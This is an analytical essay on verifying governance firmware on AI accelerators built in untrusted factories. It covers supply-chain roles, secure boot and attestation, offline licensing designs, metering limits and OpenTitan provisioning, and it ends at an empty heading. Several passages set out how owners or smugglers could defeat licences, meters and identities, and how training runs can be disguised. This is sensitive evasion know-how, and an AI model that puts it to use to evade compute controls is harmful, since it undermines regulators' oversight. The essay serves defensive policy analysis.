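# Verifying governance firmware on AI chips made in untrusted factories

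## How AI chips are made and who has to trust whom

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks. Developers of the largest AI systems use hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers have proposed building rules about AI into these chips because governments can count and inspect physical objects more easily than software. The usual proposal relies on governance firmware. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, beneath the operating system. Governance firmware reports on how the chip is used or enforces rules on its use, for example by slowing down a chip whose licence has expired.

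Similar mechanisms are already in use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives the examples of the iPhone, whose security hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. High-end data-centre AI chips are also few enough that controlling each one is conceivable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that they made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

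Verifying governance firmware is hard because the company that designs an AI chip does not make it. Other firms fabricate the chip, package it, test it and build it into servers. At some point in this process, someone has to install the firmware and give the chip the keys it will later use to identify itself. Years later, perhaps on another continent, someone else has to confirm that the firmware is still there. By then many firms have handled the chip, and its owner may want the firmware removed.

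### Keys, signatures and fuses

A hash is a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so anyone who has the correct hash can check whether a file is the right one. A digital signature also shows who signed the file. The signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). The signer then uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Only the holder of the private key can make this signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. In an endorsement certificate, the vendor states that a public key belongs to a genuine chip.

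All of this depends on private keys staying secret. Vendors can keep the keys that sign firmware and certificates in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that signs what its operators submit and never releases the key. This stops a thief from copying the key, but an insider can still submit a file that should not be signed.

A chip stores its permanent settings in fuses, a one-time-programmable memory in which a bit cannot be unset once it is set. Fuses can hold a device secret, a random value unique to one chip from which its identity keys are derived, and can record whether the test and debug ports are still enabled. The root of trust is the small block of hardware and fixed code that every later security check assumes is correct. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains that designers should keep it small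 because a root of trust in hardware, though harder to tamper with, is also hard to patch.

Two checks build on that root. In secure boot, the root of trust uses a stored public key at power-on to check the vendor's signature on the first piece of firmware, and does not load it if the signature is bad. Each piece then checks the next. Attestation gives someone outside the chip, called the verifier, evidence of what code the chip loaded. The chip hashes each piece of code as it loads, then signs the collected hashes, called measurements, with its own private key. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values that approved firmware should produce.

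Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so the chip need not hold any secret. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who obtains that key can forge the chip's reports. A factory worker who reads the private key can therefore ruin attestation for that chip without changing anything on it.

Current accelerators already have these parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a RAND description of NVIDIA's H100 in which the factory fuses keys onto the chip, secure boot checks signed firmware, and the chip issues attestation reports. It remains an open problem how far a verifier can rely on these parts when it does not trust the people who installed them.

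### From the design office to the data centre

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a convenient example because the companies that build it have been fairly open about who does what. It is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs (the accelerators) and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA (2026) says the supply chain for the Vera Rubin platform includes more than 350 factories in 30 countries, and lists its "reliance on third parties to manufacture, assemble, package and test" its products as a business risk.

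NVIDIA's own engineers design the circuits and write the accelerator's firmware, and the company controls the keys that sign the firmware. The engineers could put anything into the chip, deliberately or by mistake, and every copy would contain it.

The design then goes to a foundry as a layout file. For Vera Rubin the foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, whose 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes NVIDIA named in a November 2026 release. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils that print the circuit pattern onto silicon wafers, and then cuts the wafers into identical dies or ships them whole. It can read the whole layout, including any code or key fixed in the circuit pattern, so a secret shared by all chips is not safe there. It could also alter the masks or print more wafers than the customer ordered. It cannot get a chip's individual secret from the masks, because a mask prints the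 same pattern every time and each chip's identity has to come later. Nothing suggests that TSMC cheats its customers, and its business would be unlikely to survive if it did. A verifier still has to consider what a foundry could do, especially if the verifier is from a country that Taiwan's government regards as hostile.

Packaging joins the compute dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a slab of fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS. NVIDIA is also paying for capacity at two outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs): Amkor, which is expanding in Arizona and South Korea, and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) in Taiwan. NVIDIA says SPIL's new lines will handle bumping (adding the solder contacts), interposer fabrication, assembly and test. The substrates come from Kinsus, Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung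 Electro-Mechanics. A packager could substitute a die, insert a component between processor and memory, or set aside working dies. O'Gara and colleagues identify the joints between compute dies, memory and interposer as places where an attacker may find a weakness without breaching the AI chip itself.

Testing requires deeper access to the chip than any other production step. A tester has to reach circuits that customers never use, so it connects through ports that can read and set the chip's internal state, and the same station can burn fuses. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese testing specialist, is part of an expansion NVIDIA announced in October 2026, which includes doubling test capacity between 2026 and 2027. If a vendor has its device secrets written during testing, a dishonest test house could read a secret and copy it into a second chip. It could also leave a debug port open,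 or record a working die as scrap and sell it. Testing is probably the point in the chain most exposed to theft of device identities, and much of factory key handling exists to prevent that theft.

Contract manufacturers then build the boards, trays and racks. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Pegatron and Inventec make Vera Rubin systems, as do brands such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. By NVIDIA's count, 25 factory sites send rack parts to Taiwan's assembly lines. Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys assembled the first production rack and shipped it to Microsoft, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達雙引擎發動！新一代產品價格翻倍 廣達、緯穎等業績將起飛* (聯合新聞網). Each rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, and robots assemble a compute tray in about a minute.

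A server builder also loads and checks firmware. ASUS (2026) describes six layers of validation, first on single nodes and then on full racks. They cover the BIOS (the host computer's start-up firmware) and the BMC (a small controller for managing the server remotely), then power cycling, stress tests and NVIDIA's own diagnostics. These tests are meant to find faults, so an accelerator that carries altered firmware but computes correctly could pass all of them. The builder could install an outdated firmware version, tamper with the management controller, or fit a different module from the one on the packing list. The builder should not be able to read the device secret if the chip is properly locked.

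Chips often pass through other companies between the factory and the user. NVIDIA states in its fiscal 2026 annual report that its direct customers include equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors, so the vendor's first buyer may not be the final one. Ruiloba Portilla describes one protection for chips in transit, which locks the start-up process until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This protects the customer against a dishonest courier, but it doesn't help a regulator who is worried about the customer.

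CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre where inspectors could see them, and then shipped them to China. The chips may all have been genuine, so checking their authenticity might not have exposed the smuggling.

The owner of an accelerator has the most time to tamper with it, because the owner keeps it for years behind its own locked doors, while a factory has it for days or weeks. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI work, so businesses already take boards apart and rebuild them at scale. CNAS warns that commercial security mechanisms of this kind are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. NVIDIA nevertheless advertises that Vera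 Rubin offers "hardware-level attestation to ensure the system is tamper-proof". This claim is too strong, because a signed report shows only what the chip measured, and an attacker who has extracted the signing key can forge the report.

### Three kinds of distrust

Ansari sorts possible attackers into commercial firms, non-state groups and nation states. Sorting the parties that do the checking is just as useful, because the same document can be sufficient proof for one of them and worthless to another.

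A vendor that distrusts its factory is in the easiest position, because it knows its own design and trusts its own signing keys. Its concerns are common in the electronics trade, and Ruiloba Portilla lists them as counterfeiting, unauthorised production and the insertion of malicious hardware or software. If the vendor's records show that it issued a certificate for a chip, and the chip can prove that it holds the matching private key, the vendor has most of the assurance it wants.

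A regulator has to consider that the vendor may cheat as well, and that the owner may attack the chip after delivery. The vendor could sign a second firmware version without the governance functions and give it to a favoured customer. Secure boot would accept that version because its signature is valid. So the regulator needs reference values for code that it or an independent laboratory has reviewed, and some assurance about what else the vendor has signed. Present practice falls far short of this. Ansari finds that the compute rules of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

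The third position belongs to a state that distrusts the vendor, the factory, the owner and the other side's regulator. If the vendor and the regulator are in the same country, a foreign government will suspect that one could order the other to sign an exemption. It may also fear a back door in the firmware itself. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door for government access, and a rival state cannot safely assume that nobody will try again. Such a state can rely only on what its own people have checked or on a process in which they took part. No hardware is likely to be completely tamper-proof. Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves visible traces, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections.

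| Evidence | Vendor that distrusts its factory | Regulator that also distrusts vendor or owner | State that distrusts all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory's counts of good and scrapped chips | If they match the vendor's own records | If its auditors can check them on site | Only against its own inspectors' counts |
| Vendor's endorsement certificate | Yes | As proof of origin, with an audit of how the vendor issues certificates | No, unless it shares control of issuing |
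| Attestation from the chip | Yes, if the device secret never leaked | If the reference value comes from reviewed code | Only after its own study of the design, keys and sample chips |
| Laboratory review of code and design | Helpful | Yes, if the laboratory is independent | If its own experts take part |
| Physical inspection of random samples | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it picks the samples and brings the instruments |

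Physical inspection is the only kind of evidence that all three can reasonably accept, but it is also the slowest. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Signed evidence is easy enough to collect from every chip every day. Most practical schemes will probably have to inspect a few chips to justify trusting the signatures of the rest.

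### What can go wrong

A scheme for installing and verifying governance firmware has to exclude at least these failures:

- Wrong or old firmware. The chip runs code without the governance functions, or an earlier version with a known hole. Old versions are awkward because the vendor really did sign them and the signature stays valid.
- Stolen keys. With one chip's device secret a thief can impersonate that chip. With the vendor's firmware-signing key he can write firmware that every chip of the model will accept.
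- Cloned identities. Two chips carry the same device secret, and the owner lets the compliant one answer every request while the other works unobserved.
- Unrecorded extra chips. The foundry prints surplus wafers, or the test house writes off working dies. No register lists the result.
- Debug access left open. Someone uses a test port to change the code in memory after secure boot has checked it, and the attestation still shows the approved hash.
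- Altered hardware. A malicious circuit (a hardware Trojan) enters through the masks, or a component appears on the board that the design does not include. O'Gara and colleagues observe that smaller features and more complex packaging make chips harder to attack precisely, and Trojans harder to find.
- Replacement after delivery. The owner passes inspection with one set of chips and then moves them or swaps them for others, much as the Malaysian buyer did.

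Some of these problems defeat the checks meant to catch others. For example, correct measurements from a chip with an open debug port provide little assurance, and a valid certificate does not help if a copy of its private key exists elsewhere.

### The claim to be proved

The claim is that every AI chip the rule covers is a genuine chip of the approved design, runs the approved governance firmware, cannot run any other firmware in its place, and appears on a complete list of covered chips.

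The first part, that this is a genuine chip, depends on an identity that nobody has copied and hardware that nobody has altered. It comes first because a program on an ordinary computer can use a stolen device secret to report any measurement. Evidence about code is therefore worthless until the chip's identity is established.

Attestation most directly supports the claim that the chip runs this code, but only for the moment of the report. The claim that the chip cannot run other code is stronger because it covers every future start-up. It requires working secure boot, a block on old versions, closed debug ports and a signing key that stays under control. A chip can attest to some of these settings, but not that its vendor will never sign other code.

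The last part, that no unlisted chips exist, differs in kind from the others. No chip can give evidence about chips that nobody has shown to the verifier, however good its cryptography. The evidence has to come from counting, and Ansari compares a chip registry that runs from fabrication to destruction with the accounting of nuclear material. Fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at or near the leading edge (below 14 nanometres) as of 2023, which helps. In its simplest form the account is a balance:

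dies printed = dies in certified chips + dies destroyed + dies in stock

Suppose a foundry makes 60,000 dies for a design that uses one die per chip. The vendor certifies 45,000 chips and the test house reports 14,000 dies destroyed, so 1,000 should be in the storeroom. If they are missing and they work, someone has enough for almost fourteen 72-chip racks. But every number comes from a company that the verifier may have reason to doubt, and the totals would still add up if the test house reported working dies as destroyed.

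## What the governance firmware has to do

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it later asked the public for technical ideas to support such controls. Two think tanks published proposals in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* described a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence. At RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described a similar scheme called offline licensing, in which the chip checks a signed permission without connecting to the issuer.

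CNAS complained that export controls are hard to enforce and must be broad to be effective, which hurts American chip firms. If a smuggled chip stopped working when its licence ran out, the government could aim the controls at particular users and uses instead.

Researchers have proposed four main functions for governance firmware. Licensing lets the chip run only while it holds a valid permission. Usage metering counts how much work the chip has done. Location reporting gives evidence of where the chip is, usually from how long it takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Workload reporting covers what the chip was computing, for instance how much computation or which dataset a training run used.

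Of the four, only licensing can stop a chip. The others produce reports, and an owner can withhold any report they dislike. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a way to combine reporting with licensing. Chips periodically send out certificates about their work, and they lose some of their functions if no confirmation of receipt comes back in time. Any scheme that must work on an unwilling owner will probably need something like this, so the details of licensing matter even to a regulator who mainly wants information.

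### Petrie's offline licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out to design the simplest version of offline licensing that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it has already sold. A licence in his design is a small file that contains:

- the device ID of the one chip it applies to
- a licence ID, a number that goes up with each new licence
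- an allowance, measured in clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock)
- the regulator's digital signature over all of this.

The chip handles the file as follows.

1. Secure boot finishes.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's local memory for a licence and checks four things: the device ID matches, the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature is valid.
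3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for more and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its ID in secure storage and then adds the allowance to a meter. The record has to come first, or an owner who could interrupt the write would get the allowance and keep the licence.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and goes back to step 2.

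Petrie measures use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they approximate running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. He aims only to switch chips on or off, so he doesn't need a finer measure. The RAND version is milder when a licence expires, with the chip dropping to 1% of its performance, according to Ansari.

The firmware contains the regulator's public key, which the chip needs for the signature check. The vendor's signature on the firmware prevents the owner from replacing that key, but the vendor could sign a new version containing a different regulator key. In this design, the vendor can therefore overrule the regulator with a single update. Petrie thinks that vendors should not decide who gets licences, because they have conflicting interests, such as avoiding the bad publicity of refusing a customer. For future chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI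 Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardwiring the key into the circuit so that nobody can change it with an update.

Petrie's 2024 paper also ranks the hardware features the scheme needs. He gives high importance to firmware verification with rollback protection, because an owner who can load altered or older firmware can bypass the licence. He gives the same rank to non-volatile memory that an attacker cannot easily modify, which holds the device ID and the record of used licences. He gives medium importance to attestation, redundant meters, and tamper evidence or tamper-proofing. For chips already in customers' hands, attestation probably deserves a higher rank. Without it, a regulator cannot tell remotely whether an owner installed the update, and Petrie himself wants owners to prove by attestation that the old firmware can no longer run.

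Besides secure boot, the H100 has rollback protection and key revocation, according to NVIDIA's product brief. Rollback protection needs secure memory to store the oldest permitted version number, so Petrie infers that the H100 has both essential features. He could not determine how much of that memory is free.

### How long a licence lasts

The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. For a chip running continuously at an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second, that is

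10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A chip would need about 268 of these licences for five years of service, and it has to record each one it uses. Petrie suggests keeping this record in spare fuses and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If it has 64, it can record at most 64 used licences, whatever the encoding, because fuse memory can register a change only by setting at least one more bit. Those licences would last about 14 months at 6.8 days each.

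To make 64 licences cover five years (1,826 days), each has to last longer:

1,826 ÷ 64 ≈ 28.5 days

28.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.7 × 10^9 ≈ 4.2 × 10^15 cycles

Larger licences weaken the regulator's control. If the regulator stops issuing licences in an emergency, a chip that has just started a 28.5-day licence will keep running for four weeks, while one on the smaller licence will stop within seven days.

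The 28.5-day figure is a best case, because the chip loses any unused allowance when switched off. Every restart uses up another licence and another fuse. An operator who switched a chip off once a week would exhaust 64 fuses in 64 weeks, however large the licences were, and the chip could then never accept another licence. Server builders such as ASUS also power-cycle machines during factory testing, so the vendor would have to activate licensing after those tests or lose fuses before delivery. An intruder who had a stock of licences and could restart a server at will might permanently disable its chips in an afternoon.

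A new chip can have more memory, but a firmware update cannot add fuses to a chip already sold. One variant of Petrie's 2025 design has about 2,000 bits of antifuse memory, another one-time-programmable type, which is enough for a licence every day for five years.

### Cheating with licences

An owner might try to forge a licence. The regulator's signature prevents this as long as nobody steals its private key, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forgery as a major enforcement risk because the key could be stolen. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge a licence.

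Reusing a genuine licence is easier to attempt. The chip guards against it by recording which licences have been used, but this works only if the owner can't alter the memory that holds the record. The owner can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory. Having the chip sign the record doesn't help much, because the owner can copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, and the old record's signature will still be valid. Storing the record in fuses prevents this because nobody can restore them to an earlier state.

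Copying one licence onto a thousand chips fails if each chip has its own device ID and the owner cannot change it. If a chip has no such ID but has secure memory, the firmware can generate a random ID and store it there. The ID does not need to be secret, since the owner has to read it to apply for a licence.

An owner can stockpile valid licences and use them after the regulator stops issuing new ones, without breaking any rule that the chip can check. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences, the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The regulator can then limit how many are outstanding. If each chip has two 28.5-day licences, it could run continuously for at most 57 days after the regulator stops issuing them. If the regulator issued a year's supply at once to save paperwork, it would be unable to halt those chips for a year.

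The owner could also attack the meter, for example by interfering with the wires that carry its signal. Petrie proposes taking several readings and comparing them. A mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance, or the attacker could keep trying until he succeeded. With that penalty, a false alarm could take up to four weeks of paid-for computing time from an honest owner. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms can cause real operational trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips.

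Petrie only sketches defences against two other attacks. An owner might find a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison between meter and allowance, so Petrie would tie that comparison to operations the chip has to perform often. The owner might also disable the halt itself, and Petrie says only that the defence depends on how the vendor implements the halt. This is the least developed part of the design, and it matters because the rest of the licence is useless if the chip keeps computing after its allowance reaches zero.

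None of these defences helps against an owner who lies to the regulator. The smuggler's Malaysian shell company could have applied for licences in its own name and emailed them to China, because a licence is valid for a particular chip wherever that chip is. Petrie relies on unannounced inspections to catch this. If chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them, and they stop working within days or weeks as their existing licences run out. This would improve on present export controls, under which a smuggled chip works indefinitely, but it depends on inspectors coming back after the first visit.

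### Stored licences or fresh authorisation

Petrie's 2024 paper also sketches a version that needs no record of used licences. At each start-up, the chip generates a request containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back. The chip accepts the reply only if it matches the request it has just made, so it rejects old replies.

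Petrie's 2025 design makes this the normal method. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and rises only when the chip receives a valid licence for the current nonce. The nonce has 128 random bits, so the chance of a repeat is negligible. An owner can't stockpile licences, because nobody can sign a reply to a nonce the chip hasn't generated yet. The owner could still ask for more allowance than the chip needs and leave it switched on, so the regulator has to keep count of what it grants.

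The reply should still include the device ID. Otherwise an approved owner could submit a smuggled chip's request as if it came from one of his own machines, and the smuggled chip would accept the reply.

Fresh authorisation makes the chip more dependent on the regulator. If a power cut restarts a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the regulator's server has to answer 100,000 requests before the cluster can resume work. Petrie expects the server to sign automatically for chips it has already approved, but then the signing key is in constant use on a connected system, where it is more exposed than a key an official takes out once a month. Some AI developers also want to keep their clusters off the internet for security, so they would have to carry requests and replies across by hand. Petrie suggests using storage devices or satellite links if the normal connection fails.

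The method's security also depends on the random number generator. If an attacker can force it to repeat an earlier number, the old authorisation for that number works again. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, but he concedes that the integrity of such generators is hard to verify, so he keeps the antifuse counter as an alternative.

For existing chips in connected data centres, fresh authorisation looks like the better choice. A regulator can plan for a busy server more easily than for spare fuses, because only the vendor knows how many there are. Stored licences suit isolated sites if the chips rarely restart.

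### What a meter can and cannot tell

Petrie's meter records time. A chip that sits idle for an hour with its clock running uses as much allowance as one that spends the hour training a model. Rules about AI usually refer to operations. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore proposes licences that each grant a quota of operations. A national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences and could decline to renew them.

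A count of operations still does not show what they were for. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 10^21 operations, which would take under twelve days at 10^15 operations a second. Their total of 10^25 would reach the EU threshold if they had trained one model. But each chip's meter would show the same number if they had spent those twelve days answering questions from the public. Conversely, a developer could disguise one large training run as several smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer does this with BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, by splitting the training into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

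More detailed meters can narrow down what work a chip is doing. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list from the RAND report that matches quantities a chip can count to the kinds of work they suggest. For example, heavy use of the floating-point units points to high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and heavy traffic between chips points to training or inference (running a finished model) spread over many of them. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the workload.

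*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a different approach, which it calls compute accounting. Each workload's certificate also records how much computation the workload used. If the verifier knows how many chips the owner has, and the owner says they ran almost continuously, the certificates should add up to nearly all the available chip-hours. An owner whose certificates cover only 70% has to explain the other 30%. A usage total is therefore enough to show that some chip-hours are unaccounted for, even if it can't show what they were used for. The method requires a complete list of chips and certificates that describe the work truthfully.

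Even with better instruments, the amount of computation would be an unreliable guide to danger. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold, a technique called distillation. Models can also become more capable by using more computation when they run, which a limit on training doesn't count. According to an analysis that Ansari cites, lowering the limits enough to catch small models would significantly disrupt ordinary academic and business work. A meter is therefore a poor basis for rules about what a model can do, and is best used to support rules about quantity, such as a cap on a company's total computation.

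### How close these functions are to use

Ansari rates each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented version, and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. A mechanism rated "Near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "Requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Function | Ansari's rating (April 2026) |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
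| Legal duty to report training above a threshold | Currently deployable |
| Licences that the chip itself enforces | Requires R&D |
| Authorisation renewed through remote attestation | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against capable attackers |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Location reporting | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
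| Workload reporting from a protected area of the chip | Requires R&D |

Metering has a low rating even though, as Petrie says, chips already count clock cycles. The H100 also has counters for operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. Ansari considers it the weakest way, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. The alternatives he discusses, Petrie's embedded off-switches and a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure (flexHEG), both need new hardware.

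In 2024, Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and, at best, deployment within a year. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years of work by leading firms, and Ansari, drawing on the same CNAS research, adds four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If work began in late 2026, they would do so between 2032 and 2034. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different levels of security. Petrie wanted to make cheating expensive and unreliable across thousands of chips, and accepted that a skilled attacker could defeat the protection on some of them. CNAS included the hardware protection needed against a determined opponent. Both could be right, and Petrie's version might be worth having for exports to countries where the main worry is theft or resale.

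Nobody seems to have published a prototype of offline licensing on an AI chip, although a vendor could have built one without publishing it. Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness and lack functional prototypes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident or trustworthy way to monitor their use, and explores how to infer a chip's activity from outside instead. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose using signed licences to carry out collective decisions about whether an AI agent may keep running. They write that hardware mechanisms including offline licensing "now prototype an enforcement substrate", but the works they cite for offline licensing, the CNAS report and Petrie's 2025 paper, describe designs, not prototypes.

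Intel On Demand, the closest commercial example, shows that a vendor can sell chips with some functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock. It is weaker evidence that such a licence would stop the owners whom export controls target from bypassing it. An Intel customer who cheats saves a fee, whereas O'Gara and colleagues expect that evading controls on AI chips could bring a significant economic or military advantage.

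## Giving each chip an identity in an untrusted factory

Licences and usage reports require every chip to have an identity that nobody can copy. The masks cannot supply one, so each chip must get its own device secret during manufacturing. The vendor must then sign an endorsement certificate for the public key that the chip derives from that secret.

The vendor's HSM sits in another company's factory, where it receives a public key and a request for a certificate. The hard part is telling whether the request comes from a genuine chip or from a laptop running a program that imitates one. If the HSM signs the laptop's request, the laptop's owner has a valid certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, and can make that fake chip report anything.

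OpenTitan is an open-source project that designs root-of-trust chips. Its *Device Provisioning* specification describes in detail how to give each chip an identity, assuming that the foundry and the OSAT may leak any secret they see. Only the chip itself and a provisioning appliance, which is a local server with its own HSM, are allowed to hold secrets on the factory floor. OpenTitan's chips are not AI accelerators, but an accelerator could contain a similar block.

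### Unlock tokens and locked transport

The chip's lifecycle state decides which test and debug access it allows. Fuses record the state, so it can only move forward. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines these states for manufacturing:

| State | What the chip allows | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Only a request to unlock it | Every die starts here |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Running code, debugging and all test functions | With an unlock token |
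| TEST_LOCKED | The same as RAW | The tester locks it for transport |
| DEV | Running code and debugging | With an exit token |
| PROD | Running code only | With an exit token |
| PROD_END | The same as PROD, but it can never enter RMA | With an exit token |
| RMA | Everything, so that the vendor can examine a returned chip | From PROD or DEV, with a token unique to the chip |
| SCRAP | Nothing except reading out the state | Without a token |

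The tokens are passwords that the test machine sends through the chip's debug port. Before the wafer is cut, the tester uses the RAW unlock token to unlock each die, then tests and calibrates it. It writes a device ID and the tokens for later stages into the fuses. It can then lock the dies before the wafers travel to the packaging and test site, so that any stolen on the way won't work. At the second site, a tester unlocks the packaged chip, tests it again, and uses the exit token to move it into PROD, which closes the debug port.

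OpenTitan's hardware refuses to store the chip's root secrets while the chip is in the RAW state or one of the test states. This is probably the best idea in the sequence, because testers have deep access only while the chip has no root secrets to steal.

The tokens protect chips well against theft in transit but poorly against the factories at either end. The RAW unlock token is the same for every chip and is part of the circuit design, so the foundry can presumably recover it from the layout. The wafer tester sends the later tokens to the die unencrypted, so the test site can record them. The vendor may also choose to use the same test tokens for every chip, in which case one leak unlocks a whole shipment.

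DEV is also a problem for a verifier, because a chip in that state can receive an identity while its debug port stays open. OpenTitan limits this problem by using the lifecycle state to calculate the chip's keys. A chip that moves from PROD to RMA gets different keys, so the vendor cannot reopen a returned chip and impersonate it. But a certificate issued to a DEV chip would still be genuine, even though anyone can debug the chip. OpenTitan's published authentication message contains a device ID and a public key but no lifecycle state, so the vendor needs some other way to avoid issuing production certificates to DEV chips.

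### How the appliance recognises a genuine chip

Before the appliance can sign anything, it has to prove its identity to the vendor's cloud service. The service then encrypts a list of device IDs and the secrets needed to sign certificates, and sends them to the appliance. The secrets belong to an intermediate key, which the vendor can revoke without replacing its main key. The appliance has secure boot and runs only signed applications.

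OpenTitan allows two methods of provisioning. If the chip generates its own secrets, the process is as follows.

1. The tester loads provisioning software onto the chip. The chip checks the software's signature against a public key in its read-only memory, so the factory cannot substitute a program of its own.
2. The chip generates its device secrets from its own source of random numbers, stores them in fuses and flash memory, and locks the fuses.
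3. The chip derives its identity key pair and sends out the public key and its device ID. It adds a message authentication code (MAC), a tag calculated from the message and a secret key that the chip and the appliance share.
4. The appliance calculates the tag with its own copy of the shared key. If the two tags differ, it refuses to continue.
5. If they match, the appliance signs the certificate and returns it with another tag, which the chip checks before installing the certificate.
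6. The tester installs the factory firmware. The hash of its first part has to match a value used in calculating the chip's identity, so different firmware there would produce a different key. The chip then compares its public key with the one in the certificate.
7. The appliance sends the certificate to the vendor's registry, which also publishes lists of revoked certificates.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* calls the resulting key the Creator Identity. The chip uses it to vouch for its hardware, its fixed start-up code and the key of its later owner.

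Only the tag in step 3 distinguishes a genuine chip from a laptop imitating one. To calculate the tag, the chip needs the shared key before it has any device secrets, and it must receive that key in factories that might leak it. OpenTitan does not publish how this works. The specification states only that no untrusted component can calculate the tag, and that the foundry and the OSAT must not collude to attack the calculation. One plausible method would combine a value hidden in the circuit, which the foundry could find, with a value written during testing, which the OSAT could record. Neither company could then calculate the key without the other's value.

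### Who could have seen the secret

In the other method, which OpenTitan calls injection, the appliance generates the device secrets. The chip creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the appliance with a tag. The appliance uses that key to encrypt the secrets and the certificate so that only the chip can decrypt them. The test machine passes the encrypted package to the chip but can't read it. The chip also checks that the package came from a sender on a list in its provisioning software.

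Injection protects the secrets from the tester but not from someone who controls the appliance. Such an attacker could copy every secret the appliance generated without touching the chips, and the copying would leave no trace in the registry. The vendor could also keep copies on purpose, and its government could demand them. A rival state would probably refuse to rely on chips whose secrets someone else had once held.

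If each chip generates its own secrets, no machine outside the chip ever holds them. The provisioning software handles the secrets before the chip locks them away, so a verifier would want to review that software. An attacker who controlled the appliance could still obtain certificates for imitation chips, but an auditor might find these extra certificates, and the identities of genuine chips would remain safe.

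The main argument for injection is that the random numbers may be better, since a vendor can examine the generators in a few HSMs more thoroughly than those in every chip it makes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for another open-source root of trust, includes a compromise in which the chip combines its own random number with a value supplied during manufacturing. If the chip combines them properly, an attacker has to know both. For governance firmware, either this compromise or pure self-generation seems better than injection.

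### The Caliptra sequence
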